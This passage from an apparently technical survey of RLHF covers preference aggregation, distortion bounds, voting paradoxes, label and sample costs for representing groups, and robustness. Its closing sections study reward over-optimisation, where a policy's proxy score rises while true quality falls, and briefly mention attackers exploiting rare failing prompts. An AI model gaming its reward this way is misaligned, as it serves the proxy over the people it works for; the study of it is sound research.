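| Single reward, 6:1 mix | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10:1 mix | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

Even when the ratio between the groups was only two to one, the single reward model predicted the smaller group's choices less accurately than a coin toss. This strongly supports the basic worry about pooled training.

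The evidence for the remedy is weaker. MaxMin-RLHF seems to have been trained on an even mix of the groups, so the fairest comparison is with the single reward trained on a 1:1 mix. In that comparison, the smaller group's win rate improved by 8 percentage points, and by 2 and 3 points for two other pairs of groups. Each test used only 50 prompts, so chance alone can easily move a win rate by 7 points. The clustering stage sorted all 60 simulated annotators correctly after four rounds, but real people's preferences seldom divide so neatly into two groups.

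### How much average value the labels can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask whether preference training achieves a high average value, a less demanding goal than protecting minorities. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is highest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means the method may deliver only a fifth of the best achievable average.

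Gölz and colleagues assume that everyone has values between 0 and 1 and chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference in reward is s times the difference in value. The number s measures how consistently people choose. The paper writes it as β, but it is unrelated to the KL weight. With s = 1, someone choosing between an answer they value at 0 and one they value at 1 picks the better one 73% of the time. With s = 5, they pick it 99.3% of the time.

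Some inconsistency in people's choices helps reveal how strong their preferences are. A person who slightly prefers an answer will sometimes choose the other one, while a person who strongly prefers it almost never will. Error rates averaged over many people therefore carry some information about preference strength, but this information fades as s rises.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion better than

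(s / 2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

which is close to s/2 once s is large. At s = 5 it is about 2.5.

The proof uses a population in which, with s = 5, 2.5% of people value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 97.5% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The special answer's average value is 0.025, about two and a half times that of any other. But the strong preference of the few and the slight opposite preference of the many cancel out in the labels, so every pair of answers ties at 50–50. Even an infinite number of labels wouldn't reveal which answer is special.

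The guarantees differ between training methods. Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no permitted rival would beat in more than half of comparisons. This method doesn't fit a reward.

| Method | Distortion with no KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any method, one comparison per person | about s/2 | about s/2 |
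| Nash learning | about s/2 | about s/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | between about s and s²/4 | can grow exponentially in s, or without any bound |

These are approximations for large s. Without a KL limit, RLHF always gives the Borda winner, so its entry for that case is also the guarantee for the Borda count. Nash learning attains the best possible guarantee because its policy at least ties with every permitted rival, including the one with the highest average value. Any policy that nearly ties with that rival in votes must have at least a certain average value.

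The exponential result for RLHF comes from a mismatch between the answers annotators compare and the answers the starting model tends to give. Gölz and colleagues imagine three answers. Most people love the first, value the second slightly and don't value the third at all, while a tiny minority loves the third. Almost all comparisons involve the first answer. Because of the minority, the third answer beats the first slightly more often than the second does, so RLHF gives the third a higher reward than the second.

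However, the starting model almost never gives the popular first answer, and the KL limit stops training from changing that. Training can only shift the policy between the other two answers, and it shifts it toward the one with the higher reward, which hardly anybody values. If the KL limit were looser, the error would matter less, because the policy could move to the first answer.

How far this applies to real training is unclear. Developers often have annotators compare answers from the model they are about to train, which reduces the mismatch. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF's distortion can get when the two distributions are identical. They also analyse one prompt at a time, setting aside how a model generalises between prompts.

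A method with a better worst-case guarantee doesn't necessarily give a better result for every population. In the three-answer example, A wins every two-way vote, so Nash learning without a KL limit always produces A, just as RLHF does. Both lose the same amount, a ratio of 0.76 to 0.60, or about 1.27, and neither gives the smaller group anything.

### When majorities go in a circle

So far, every population has had a clear order of majority preference. That can fail even if each person is perfectly consistent. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options. With the options renamed X, Y and Z, the rankings from best to worst are:

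| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z |
| 4 | X, Z, Y |
| 9 | Y, Z, X |
| 4 | Z, X, Y |
| 2 | Z, Y, X |

X beats Y by 12 votes to 11, Y beats Z by 13 to 10, and Z beats X by 15 to 8. Whichever option wins, a majority would have preferred another. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the French mathematician who described it in the 1780s.

Reasonable voting rules then pick different winners. The Borda count elects Z, with 25 points to Y's 24 and X's 20. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, elects X. Ranked pairs, which drops the narrowest majority in the cycle, elects Y. Nash learning without a KL limit would randomise, giving X about 27% of the time, Y 64% and Z 9%, because no single option would be preferred to that mixture more than half the time.

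A single reward can't express a cycle of preferences, because numbers always have an order. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies what happens when developers try to fit one to such a cycle anyway. It focuses on the embedding, the list of numbers a reward model uses to describe an answer. Two answers with the same embedding must get the same reward.

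Dong and colleagues measure the excess loss, which is how much worse the reward model predicts people's choices than someone who knew the true pooled win rates. They prove that it splits exactly into two parts:

excess loss = information the embedding discards + disagreement no single reward can fit

The first part compares the true win rates with the win rates that remain after the embedding has merged some answers. The second compares those remaining win rates with the reward model's predictions. (It also includes any avoidable error in the fit, so it is pure disagreement only when the reward is as good as possible.)

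In one example with three answers, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each two-thirds of the time. Two yes-or-no features describe the answers. The first has only feature one, the second has only feature two, and the third has both.

Suppose the embedding records both features, so the reward model can tell all three answers apart. A win rate of two-thirds requires a reward difference of ln 2, or about 0.69. The three differences around the circle would have to add up to 2.08, but for any three numbers they add up to zero. The reward model minimizes its loss by giving all three answers the same reward and predicting 50–50 every time. Its excess loss is then about 0.057 per comparison, all of it from disagreement.

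If the embedding records only feature one, the first and third answers look identical. One beats the second answer two-thirds of the time and the other one-third, so together they seem to tie with it, which hides the cycle. The excess loss is still 0.057, but all of it now comes from information the embedding leaves out.

Dong and colleagues conclude that a richer embedding loses less information but exposes more disagreement that no reward can fit. They prove this for lower bounds on the two parts, assuming that each richer embedding keeps all the distinctions of the poorer one. As the embedding gets richer, the bound on lost information never rises, and the bound on the part due to cycles never falls.

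They then ran experiments on synthetic data, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi, and human judgements of chatbot conversations. They used two pretrained text encoders and tested both an explicit reward and DPO. As the number of dimensions grew, the loss from the embedding fell and the loss from disagreement rose. The total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

The trade-off can't produce the intermediate minimum on its own. If a richer embedding keeps every old distinction, its reward model can reproduce the old rewards exactly without using the new distinctions, so the best achievable total can't get worse. When the total does get worse in an experiment, the likely causes are limited data or an imperfect fit. Developers can still use the decomposition to find out whether a better description of the answers would help.

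Predictive loss is also a poor guide to representativeness. The three-answer population from earlier has no cycle, but its win rates of 60%, 60% and 60% don't fit a single reward either. The excess loss is only about 0.002, less than a twentieth of the figure for the circular example. A developer would judge the reward model nearly perfect by that number, but the resulting policy would still give the smaller group almost nothing.

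### Voting axioms and reward models

Cycles are one source of a more general difficulty. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that combine any set of individual rankings into a collective ranking. He set two modest conditions: if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking should place it higher, and the collective order of any two options should depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that with three or more options, only dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail, satisfy both conditions.

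Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual lesson, which is to give up the second condition. Pooled RLHF already violates it. In the earlier example, adding B′, a near-copy of B, changed the winner from A to B. Whoever chooses which answers to compare therefore has some control over the outcome.

Arrow assumed that the rule takes everyone's full ranking as input. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) extends the theorem to systems that receive only a random sample of people's opinions on a sample of issues, which is closer to how language models learn. If each issue has at least three outcomes and the system may combine its decisions in any way, no mechanism satisfies probabilistic versions of Arrow's two conditions together with a requirement that its results converge. A stronger theorem covers systems that, like any real model, can produce only certain combinations of decisions. For these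 systems, the impossibility depends on a particular cyclic structure among the permitted combinations.

These theorems don't apply to issues with only two outcomes. For such issues, Qiu shows that choosing the permitted policy that agrees with the most sampled votes nearly maximises agreement in the whole population, if the sample is large enough. But a chatbot can answer an open question in far more than two ways, even if annotators see only two answers at a time.

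Reward models can fail an even weaker test, Pareto optimality. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats each principle in an AI constitution, such as helpfulness or low toxicity, as a voter. Pareto optimality then requires that an answer that does better on every principle get a higher reward. Ge and colleagues had shown in 2024 that the best-fitting linear reward can violate this by scoring a less helpful and more toxic answer higher.

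Hollender and Kraiczy trace the failure to the reward model's limited capacity. In their example, a single voter cares a lot about feature two and a little about feature one. One pair of answers differs greatly on feature one. Another pair differs slightly on both features, in opposite directions. If the reward model has a fixed total weight, the best fit puts nearly all of it on feature one to account for the large difference, and the model then ranks the second pair wrongly. With several voters, disagreement can limit the weights in a similar way without any explicit constraint.

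A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily solve this. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that violations remain possible for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with suitably bounded parameters. The violations come from the combination of disagreement among voters and limited flexibility in the reward model. A model that could assign any score to each answer would avoid them, because an answer that every voter prefers to another also collects more wins.

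Changing the training data offers a partial remedy. Hollender and Kraiczy show that linear rewards regain Pareto optimality in an idealised setting where the comparisons point in all directions equally often and have the same length. Real data doesn't meet these conditions, but developers could move closer to them by selecting or reweighting comparisons. Even in the ideal setting, the reward can contradict a consistent majority. Dong and colleagues credit this line of work with a reweighted loss that also enforces majority consistency, which is more than Hollender and Kraiczy claim.

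Reweighting can also reduce the influence of near-copies. According to Hollender and Kraiczy, Procaccia and colleagues proved in 2025 that a suitably reweighted Bradley-Terry loss satisfies a clone-robustness condition. That would make it harder to change the outcome by adding answers like B′, but the developer still wouldn't learn from it how strongly anyone prefers A or B.

### What unlimited computing power would change

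Most of the limits above would remain even with unlimited computation, although Sahoo and colleagues present the difficulty of representing diverse values as computational. Arrow's theorem concerns which combinations of properties are logically possible, and Gölz and colleagues' lower bound holds even with infinitely many labels.

Several of these limits depend on the kind of information that developers collect. Suppose a developer asked people to rate the three answers from 0 to 1 instead of comparing them. By Hoeffding's inequality, 680 randomly chosen people would be enough to show that B is the best on average with 99.9% confidence. No number of ordinary comparisons from perfectly consistent people could do that. But ratings have a measurement problem, because one person's 0.7 may not mean the same as another's.

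Keeping track of who made each comparison also helps. Gölz and colleagues' lower bound covers every method when each person makes one comparison. When each person makes two or more, it covers only methods that rarely choose an answer that loses to every rival. A more elaborate method might find the special answer from patterns in each person's choices.

Computation matters more for the remedies. MaxMin-RLHF has to find the groups and train a reward model for each one. Its clustering procedure can also settle on a poor grouping, and trying many starting points takes more computation. Nash learning has to search for a policy that no permitted rival beats, and the number of possible replies to a prompt is enormous. Developers can spend money on these problems, but spending won't settle the choice between A and B, which depends on which notion of representation they accept.

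## What representing more people costs in labels and computation

To meet a chosen notion of representation, a developer needs people to consult, labels from each person, and computation to turn the labels into a policy. These requirements grow for different reasons. They depend heavily on the number of groups the developer wants to tell apart and only slightly on the size of the population.

### Sample size and population size

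The earlier estimate of 38,000 people covered only one fixed policy. Training picks the best-scoring policy from a vast number of candidates, and some candidates will fit the sample by luck.

Qiu proves a bound that covers this problem. In the simplest version, every issue has two possible outcomes, and each vote in the sample comes from a random person on a random issue. A policy's score is the share of votes it agrees with. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's score in the sample is within ε of its score in the whole population, as long as

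number of votes ≥ (c / ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

Here c is a fixed constant and V is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible the set of candidates is. V is the largest number of issues on which the set can produce every possible pattern of answers. If the only candidates are "always yes" and "always no", V is 1. For K candidates, V is at most log₂ K.

The population can be infinite, because its size doesn't appear in the formula. The number of votes needed grows polynomially in V and 1/ε. Doubling V slightly more than doubles it, and halving ε slightly more than quadruples it.

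The formula is much less useful for estimating how many votes a real language model needs. A neural network's VC dimension is typically at least as large as its number of adjustable weights. With seven billion weights and ε = 0.01, V/ε² is 7 × 10¹³ votes, or nearly 9,000 from every person alive. Real reward models learn from far fewer votes because they have already learned from pretraining which answers resemble each other. Qiu and colleagues, whose work has the same lead author, say that most bounds of this kind are too loose to mean much in practice for deep networks.

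The theorem also guarantees only average agreement, so a policy can satisfy it while the same 40% of people lose every vote.

### Where the millions come from

Large numbers appear when a developer wants an accurate figure for each group. The earlier calculation for 200 groups came to about 13 million people. For 250 groups, with the same 0.01 margin and the 0.001 chance of a miss split equally between the groups, Hoeffding's inequality gives

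m = ln(2 × 250 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.01²) = 13.12 / 0.0002 ≈ 65,600

people per group, or about 16.4 million labels in total. Hoeffding's inequality is slightly wasteful, but a normal approximation for an evenly split group still gives about 53,000.

This falls within the 10⁷ to 10⁸ samples that Sahoo and colleagues say true global representation requires. They don't derive that range, and it conflicts with one of their formulas, which makes the number of samples proportional to the number of people times the number of perturbations, divided by ε². For eight billion people, one perturbation and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 8 × 10¹³ samples. They call this growth exponential, but it is linear in both people and perturbations. They also suggest that asking people only about points of disagreement could reduce the requirement from n to √n in a clustered population of n people. For estimating an average,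 an ordinary random sample does better, because the sample size it needs doesn't depend on n.

The 16 million figure depends heavily on the required precision. The total falls to about 656,000 with ε = 0.05 and to about 164,000 with ε = 0.1.

It also assumes that each person belongs to only one group. If the 250 groups instead come from ten traits with 25 equally common categories each, everyone belongs to ten groups, and about 1.6 million people are enough. But a developer who wants an estimate for every combination of the ten traits would need about 10¹⁴ estimates, far more than there are people.

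Random sampling is an expensive way to find members of small groups. To reach 65,600 members of a group that makes up 1% of the population, a developer would have to sample about 6.6 million people. Recruiting directly from the group avoids this, provided the developer knows how to find its members.

Lambert estimates that a human label costs one to ten dollars, so 16.4 million labels would cost between $16 million and $164 million. That is a lot for a university but plausible for a large AI company. Labels from an AI model would cost less than $164,000, but they would be predictions of people's choices rather than choices people actually made.

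### What developers have collected

Sahoo and colleagues say that current systems use 10³ to 10⁴ preference pairs. Elsewhere, they use the same symbol for the number of annotators, which they put at about 10³. InstructGPT used more preference pairs and fewer annotators than these figures.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on rankings by about 40 people for about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking contained six to 36 comparisons, so there were about 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons in total.

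The public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements mentioned earlier is also larger than the claimed range suggests. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) reports that an improvement of 4.3 percentage points on the dataset's test set amounted to 368 extra cases. The test set therefore has about 8,500 comparisons, and a test set is normally only a small part of a dataset.

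Similar counts for the leading models of 2026 aren't public.

InstructGPT's developers had plenty of comparisons but very few people. A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. If each person gives k labels, and any two labels from the same person have a correlation of ρ, then

equivalent independent labels = total labels / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

With 40 people, 5,000 labels each and a correlation of 0.1, the 200,000 labels are worth about 400 labels from separate people. Doubling the labels from the same 40 people barely changes that number, though the extra labels still train the reward model on more prompts.

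Machine-made labels should be counted separately from human ones, because adding more of them doesn't increase the number of people consulted. Qiu and colleagues, for example, used about 20,000 comparisons for each of three tasks, all judged by GPT-4.

### Groups that nobody has identified

The calculation for 250 groups also assumes that the developer knows which group everyone belongs to. Often the important differences don't match country, age or any other trait recorded on a form.

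Two hypothetical populations compare answers P and Q. In the first, everyone is indifferent and chooses at random. In the second, half the people choose P nine times out of ten, and the other half choose Q nine times out of ten. P wins 50% of comparisons in both populations, so if every label is anonymous and comes from a different person, the developer cannot tell the populations apart, even with unlimited data.

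A second label from each person distinguishes the two populations, because people repeat their choice 50% of the time in the indifferent population and 82% of the time in the divided one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found a limit on learning average values from anonymous comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that this limit holds for any smoothly varying choice model, including Bradley-Terry. They also prove that no estimator of the usual kind, which minimises an average loss, can reliably measure how much people's rewards differ.

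They show that pairs of labels from the same person allow a partial correction. A developer trains an extra model to predict how likely one person is to make two particular choices. For a single comparison between P and Q, the variation in people's reward gaps is then roughly

variance ≈ (chance that a person picks P twice − (chance of picking P)²) / slope²

where the slope is that of the logistic curve at the average gap. Nobody has to answer the same question twice, because the extra model can generalise from pairs of different questions.

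In the divided population above, the estimated variance is (0.41 − 0.25) / 0.25², or 2.56, while the true variance is about 4.8. The estimate shows the split but understates it, because the formula approximates a curve with a straight line.

Shirali and colleagues add this variance to DPO's loss. In a small simulation with three equally common types of user, ordinary DPO favoured answers in the middle of the range, while the policy with the highest average reward favoured answers on either side of the middle. The corrected version also favoured these outer answers. Increasing the correction beyond its theoretical strength brought the result even closer to the best policy, which also suggests that the variance estimate is too low.

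### When anonymous comparisons are enough

The impossibility result concerns the worst possible population, but statisticians also ask whether hidden groups can usually be recovered. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, distinguishes strict identifiability, which requires a unique answer for every possible population, from generic identifiability, which allows exceptions for a negligible share of them.

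*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that two hidden Bradley-Terry groups are generically identifiable if people compare at least five answers. Counting equations suggests why the threshold is five. With n answers, there are 2n − 1 unknowns: n − 1 rewards for each group, since one can be fixed at zero, and the share of people in the first group. The data provide one win rate for each pair of answers, or n(n − 1)/2 in total, and this number first exceeds the number of unknowns when n = 5.

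| Answers | Win rates in the data | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 |

Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a single solution, so Zhang and colleagues use algebraic geometry to prove that there almost always is one. An exception occurs when two equally large groups have exactly opposite rewards. Every pair of answers then ties at 50–50, and the labels don't show how strongly either group feels. If a population is close to such an exception, learning its rewards takes a huge number of labels.

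By the same count, anonymous comparisons require more answers per prompt as the number of groups grows. With G groups and n answers there are Gn − 1 unknowns, so the data can't have enough equations unless n is at least 2G + 1. For 250 groups, that means 501 answers to a single prompt. A reward model that shares information between prompts might need fewer, but only if each group's preferences follow a pattern across prompts.

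Rankings contain much more information than separate comparisons, because all the choices in a ranking come from one person. *Efficiently Learning Mixtures of Mallows Models* (2018) cites a result by Zhao and colleagues on full rankings of n answers under the Plackett-Luce model, an extension of Bradley-Terry. Up to ⌊(n − 2)/2⌋! groups are generically identifiable (the brackets mean rounding down, and "!" means factorial), which allows 720 groups with 14 answers.

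InstructGPT's longest rankings had nine answers, enough for six groups by this formula. But the result requires many people to rank the same answers, and OpenAI had only one person label most of its prompts. Asking several people to rank answers to the same prompt would have covered fewer prompts for the same number of rankings.

These results assume unlimited data. *Efficiently Learning Mixtures of Mallows Models* gives a guarantee for limited data under another model, in which each group has a central ranking and a person's ranking is less likely the more pairs it orders differently from that central ranking. For a fixed number of groups k, the data and running time are polynomial in the number of items, but they include a factor that grows like a power of 1/γ^(k²), where a small γ means the groups are hard to tell apart. With γ = 0.1, 1/γ^(k²) is 10⁴ for two groups and 10²⁵ for five. This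 guarantee is for one algorithm and doesn't rule out a faster one.

### When every group answers every question

Shirali and colleagues show that direct training, which skips the reward model as DPO does, can learn the policy with the highest average reward if the developer knows the groups and can collect a label from each of them on every comparison. The method relies on comparisons where all the groups agree.

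If the groups choose independently, the odds that they all prefer Q rather than all preferring P are the product of each group's odds. Under Bradley-Terry, this product is

e^(sum of the groups' reward gaps)

The sum is the average gap times the number of groups, so the unanimous labels reveal the average directly.

The developer throws away every comparison on which the groups disagree. If ten groups each choose P or Q independently and with equal probability, they all agree once in 512 comparisons on average. Each comparison takes ten labels, so the developer pays for an average of 5,120 labels to get one usable result. With 20 groups, all of them agree about once in 524,000 comparisons.

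Representing more groups takes exponentially more data, and Shirali and colleagues prove that a better loss function can't avoid that within this type of training. They assume that the loss depends on the answers only through their probabilities under the trained and reference policies. With more than three types of user, any such loss that learns the right policy must discard the disagreements.

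A different training method avoids it. The developer can fit a separate reward model for each group, average their scores, use the averages to relabel the data, and then run DPO. This uses every label, and the number of reward models grows only in proportion to the number of groups.

Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimity method on Llama-3-8B with three types of simulated user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The table shows how often each method agreed with the true average reward.

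| Training | Ordinary pooled labels | Unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| DPO | 67.4% | 71.7% |

The gain came with much more data. For each pair of answers, the researchers kept drawing labels from all three types until all three agreed, while ordinary training got one label per pair. The experiment confirms that unanimous labels contain the right information, but not that collecting them is a good use of a fixed budget.

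### Computing the fairest ranking

Computation can be a barrier even when the developer already has everyone's preferences. Kemeny's rule, a method from voting theory, chooses the ranking that has the fewest total disagreements with the voters, counted pair by pair.

In the 23-voter example from the previous section, 10 voters prefer Z to Y, 8 prefer X to Z and 12 prefer X to Y, so the ranking Y, Z, X has 30 disagreements with the voters. Kemeny's rule picks this ranking because the other five have between 32 and 39.

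Three options have six possible rankings, but ten have 3.6 million and 20 have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Finding the best ranking is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless one also exists for thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe are hard. The difficulty comes from the number of options, since the problem is NP-hard even with four voters.

Even so, this difficulty can usually be worked around. If majority preferences contain no cycle, sorting the options by majority vote gives the ranking with the fewest disagreements. If there are cycles, an exact method that works through subsets of options instead of whole rankings can easily handle 20 options, which have only about a million subsets. The best of the voters' own rankings can also serve as an approximation, since it never has more than twice the minimum number of disagreements.

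RLHF also doesn't have to use Kemeny's rule. It could use the Borda count, which needs only addition. A developer might still prefer Kemeny's rule for its properties, and the hardness result is a reason to approximate it. That result doesn't limit representation in general.

### Agreement between many people

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, an earlier version of the paper on intrinsic barriers, Nayebi (2025) works out how much N agents must communicate to agree on M objectives. The agents start with different beliefs, and they agree when, with high probability, every two agents' expectations of each objective are within ε of each other.

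For agents with unlimited computing power, Nayebi gives a procedure that needs at most on the order of

M × N² × D + M³ × N⁷ / (ε² × δ²)

messages, where D is the number of possible states of a task. This is polynomial in the number of people, but N⁷ for a thousand people is 10²¹. The formula is exponential only where D is, as when 50 yes-or-no features produce about 10¹⁵ states.

Nayebi also claims that for some objectives, any procedure needs at least on the order of M × N² × log(1/ε) bits. In the proof, each agent holds a private number, and the objective is the sum of those numbers on a fixed scale. Any two agents must exchange about log(1/ε) bits to agree, and the proof sums this over all pairs.

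That last step overcounts the communication needed, because one message can serve many pairs. The agents can each send their numbers to a coordinator, who adds them up and sends everyone the total. With a thousand agents and ε = 0.01, about 20 bits in each direction per agent is enough, or 40,000 bits for each objective. The claimed bound, which grows with N², would require several million bits. The argument does support a lower bound proportional to M × N × log(1/ε), since every agent has to communicate something.

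The lower bound on the resources needed for agreement therefore rises with the number of people and objectives, but it becomes exponential only if one of those numbers is itself exponential in some other quantity. For agents with limited computing power, the paper reports exponential slowdowns, but these are upper bounds for its own procedure.

### What people's feedback can carry

In *The Alignment Bottleneck*, Cao (2025) looks for a limit in the human judgements themselves. People compress what they value into a judgement, then express it as a label, and each step can lose information. The capacity C is the most information about their values that can pass through both steps, averaged over contexts.

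The bound uses a set of M different value profiles, each of which calls for a different action. In the simplest case, where the right action has a loss of 0 and any wrong one has a loss of 1, it says

average loss ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

with C in bits. For about a million profiles, log₂ M is 20. If a person gives one yes-or-no label, C is at most 1, so the loss is at least 0.9.

Cao concludes that adding labels can't overcome the bound while capacity and the complexity of the values stay fixed. Whether more labels help depends on whose profile they describe. Labels from other people don't help identify this person's profile, but more labels from the same person can increase C, and with 19 perfectly informative yes-or-no labels the bound falls to zero. If the labels describe one profile shared by the whole population, every additional label can help.

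The limit is more convincing when the relevant information is already missing from a person's judgement. Someone who can't see a flaw in a legal argument won't reveal it by answering more questions, so the developer needs better-informed annotators or tools that help annotators judge. The required capacity grows only with the logarithm of M, the number of possible profiles, so doubling M adds one bit.

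### An exponential cost that disappeared

In online RLHF, people label new answers while the model trains. In every earlier known guarantee for it, the number of samples needed also grew exponentially with R_max, the largest difference in reward between two answers. Xie and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that this might be unavoidable. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that avoids it.

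The problem comes from comparing good answers with bad ones. Suppose two answers have rewards 9 and 10 points higher than a weak reference answer's. Under Bradley-Terry, the first loses to the reference about once in 8,100 comparisons and the second about once in 22,000. Telling them apart reliably this way would take roughly 250,000 comparisons per answer. If the two answers are compared directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 40 comparisons are enough.

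The new algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore improves the sampler in rounds. Each round trains a policy against answers from a fixed sampler, then makes that policy the sampler for the next round. The reward rises by at least a constant amount per round until the sampler is good enough, so it takes about R_max rounds. Within each round, a bonus encourages the policy to try answers that might win more comparisons.

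Chen and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows no faster than R_max⁷, up to logarithmic factors. They assume that win probabilities are linear in a set of known features and that the set of possible rewards includes the true one, though an appendix relaxes the linearity assumption. They also assume that everyone shares a single reward, so the result doesn't reduce the extra labels and computation needed when people disagree.

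The practical gain is harder to judge. Ignoring constants, R⁷ is larger than e^R until R reaches about 21.5, where the worse answer would win only about once in two billion comparisons. In experiments with an eight-billion-parameter model and labels from a reward model rather than people, SE-POPO won 73.3% of comparisons on held-out prompts, against 72.4% for repeated DPO and 73.0% for an earlier exploration method.

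The result still matters for the trilemma because choosing comparisons differently removed an apparent barrier, which a series of earlier methods with exponential guarantees had suggested.

### Getting more from each label

Qiu and colleagues try to reduce the number of labels by having the model write a tree of text, instead of writing each answer independently as is usual. The answers share an opening and then branch, and each path from the root to a tip is a complete answer. Annotators compare pairs of paths.

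Their theory treats answers as points in a network, linked by comparisons and by similarities the pretrained model has already learned. A reward model can estimate the difference in reward between two answers by following links from one to the other, and the estimate is less certain when the route is longer or noisier.

For a dataset of n comparisons, Qiu and colleagues find that the tree reduces average uncertainty by a factor of up to order log n / log log n. Ignoring an unknown constant factor, that is about 4.3 for 20,000 comparisons and 6.0 for 20 million. The tree has this advantage when tasks are very diverse and labels are scarce, but independent answers do better once labels are abundant. In the other cases they study, both methods reduce uncertainty at the same rate.

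The methods were compared using models with seven billion parameters. The model trained with tree-structured data won 74% of the comparisons on conversation, 63% on school mathematics and 58% on dialogue summaries, an average of 65%.

GPT-4 both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the win rates measure how well each method captured GPT-4's preferences. The labelling instructions also differed for the trees, where GPT-4 saw the shared opening as context and could concentrate on the part that varied. This may account for some of the gain. Because GPT-4 was the only judge, the experiment included no disagreement between people. A developer could combine tree-structured answers with labels from many groups, but would still need enough people from each group to learn what that group prefers.

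## What robustness means here, and what worst-case guarantees cost

How hard it is to make a model robust depends heavily on which change the developer wants to guard against. The trilemma's definition of robustness averages over perturbations without specifying them.

### Four kinds of change

| What changes | What stays fixed | Average-case guarantee | Worst-case guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompts | People's preferences and the trained policy | Few failures on prompts drawn from a stated distribution | No failure on any prompt in a stated set |
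| The answers, because training moves the policy | Prompts, people and the reward model | Small reward errors, on average, over the starting model's answers | Small reward errors for every policy that training could reach |
| The training labels | Prompts, answers and people's real preferences | A good policy if a stated share of labels flips at random | A good policy whichever labels an attacker flips, up to a stated share |
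| The population | Prompts and answers | A good result for one predicted mix of people | A good result for every mix in a stated set |

Developers cause the change in answers themselves. The other three can happen by accident or because someone wants the model to fail.

### How far a clean test result carries

As calculated earlier, about 6,900 random tests without a failure support a failure rate below 0.001 at 99.9% confidence. This bound applies to prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts. If the mix of prompts changes, but no prompt is more than k times as common in use as it was in testing, the failure rate can't exceed k × 0.001. With k = 10, it stays below 1%.

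An attacker can make k enormous. If a phrasing that defeats the policy appears once in ten million ordinary prompts, an attacker who sends only that phrasing makes it ten million times as common. The limit then becomes 10,000, which is uninformative because a failure rate cannot exceed 1.

Average-case and worst-case guarantees are therefore the two ends of a scale set by k. At k = 1 the new prompts have the same distribution as the old ones, and with no limit on k an attacker can choose any prompt.

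### An accurate reward model can train a bad policy

The same multiplication explains how a reward model can do well on its training data and still produce a bad policy, which is sometimes called error-regret mismatch. The error is the reward model's average mistake on the data, and the regret is how far the trained policy falls short of the best available policy.

Suppose the ordinary answers to a prompt have rewards close to 0, but once in 10,000 samples the starting model gives a terrible answer. That answer should score −10, but the reward model gets the sign wrong and scores it 10. The average error over the starting model's answers is only 0.002. About one random pair in 5,000 contains the terrible answer, so the mistake would barely affect the results of a test on held-out comparisons.

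Training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales, so the result depends heavily on the KL weight β:

| β | How often the policy gives the terrible answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5% | −0.15 |
| 1 | 69% | −6.9 |
| 0.5 | 99.998% | −10.0 |

In general, training can make an answer at most e^(R/β) times as common as it was before, where R is the range of the learned rewards. The average error on the new policy's answers is therefore at most e^(R/β) times the average error on the old policy's answers. With R = 10 and β = 1, that factor is about 22,000. To guarantee an average error below 0.1 on the new policy's answers, the developer would need an average error below about 0.000005 on the old policy's answers.

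This requirement grows exponentially as β falls, even with one prompt and one annotator. But it applies to a developer who labels only the starting model's answers. A developer who pauses training halfway and labels some of the policy's own answers will soon see the terrible answer, because by then it is common.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

Experiments show the same effect in language models, where researchers call it reward over-optimisation or reward hacking. To measure it, they need to know the true reward, so they usually use a large reward model in place of the human. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang et al., NeurIPS 2024) used a model with seven billion parameters as this "gold" standard, trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements, and then trained a policy with 1.4 billion parameters against each proxy.

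As the policy moved away from its starting point, the score from a standard proxy kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The decline was much worse when Miao and colleagues deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons, so corrupted labels and over-optimisation can compound each other.

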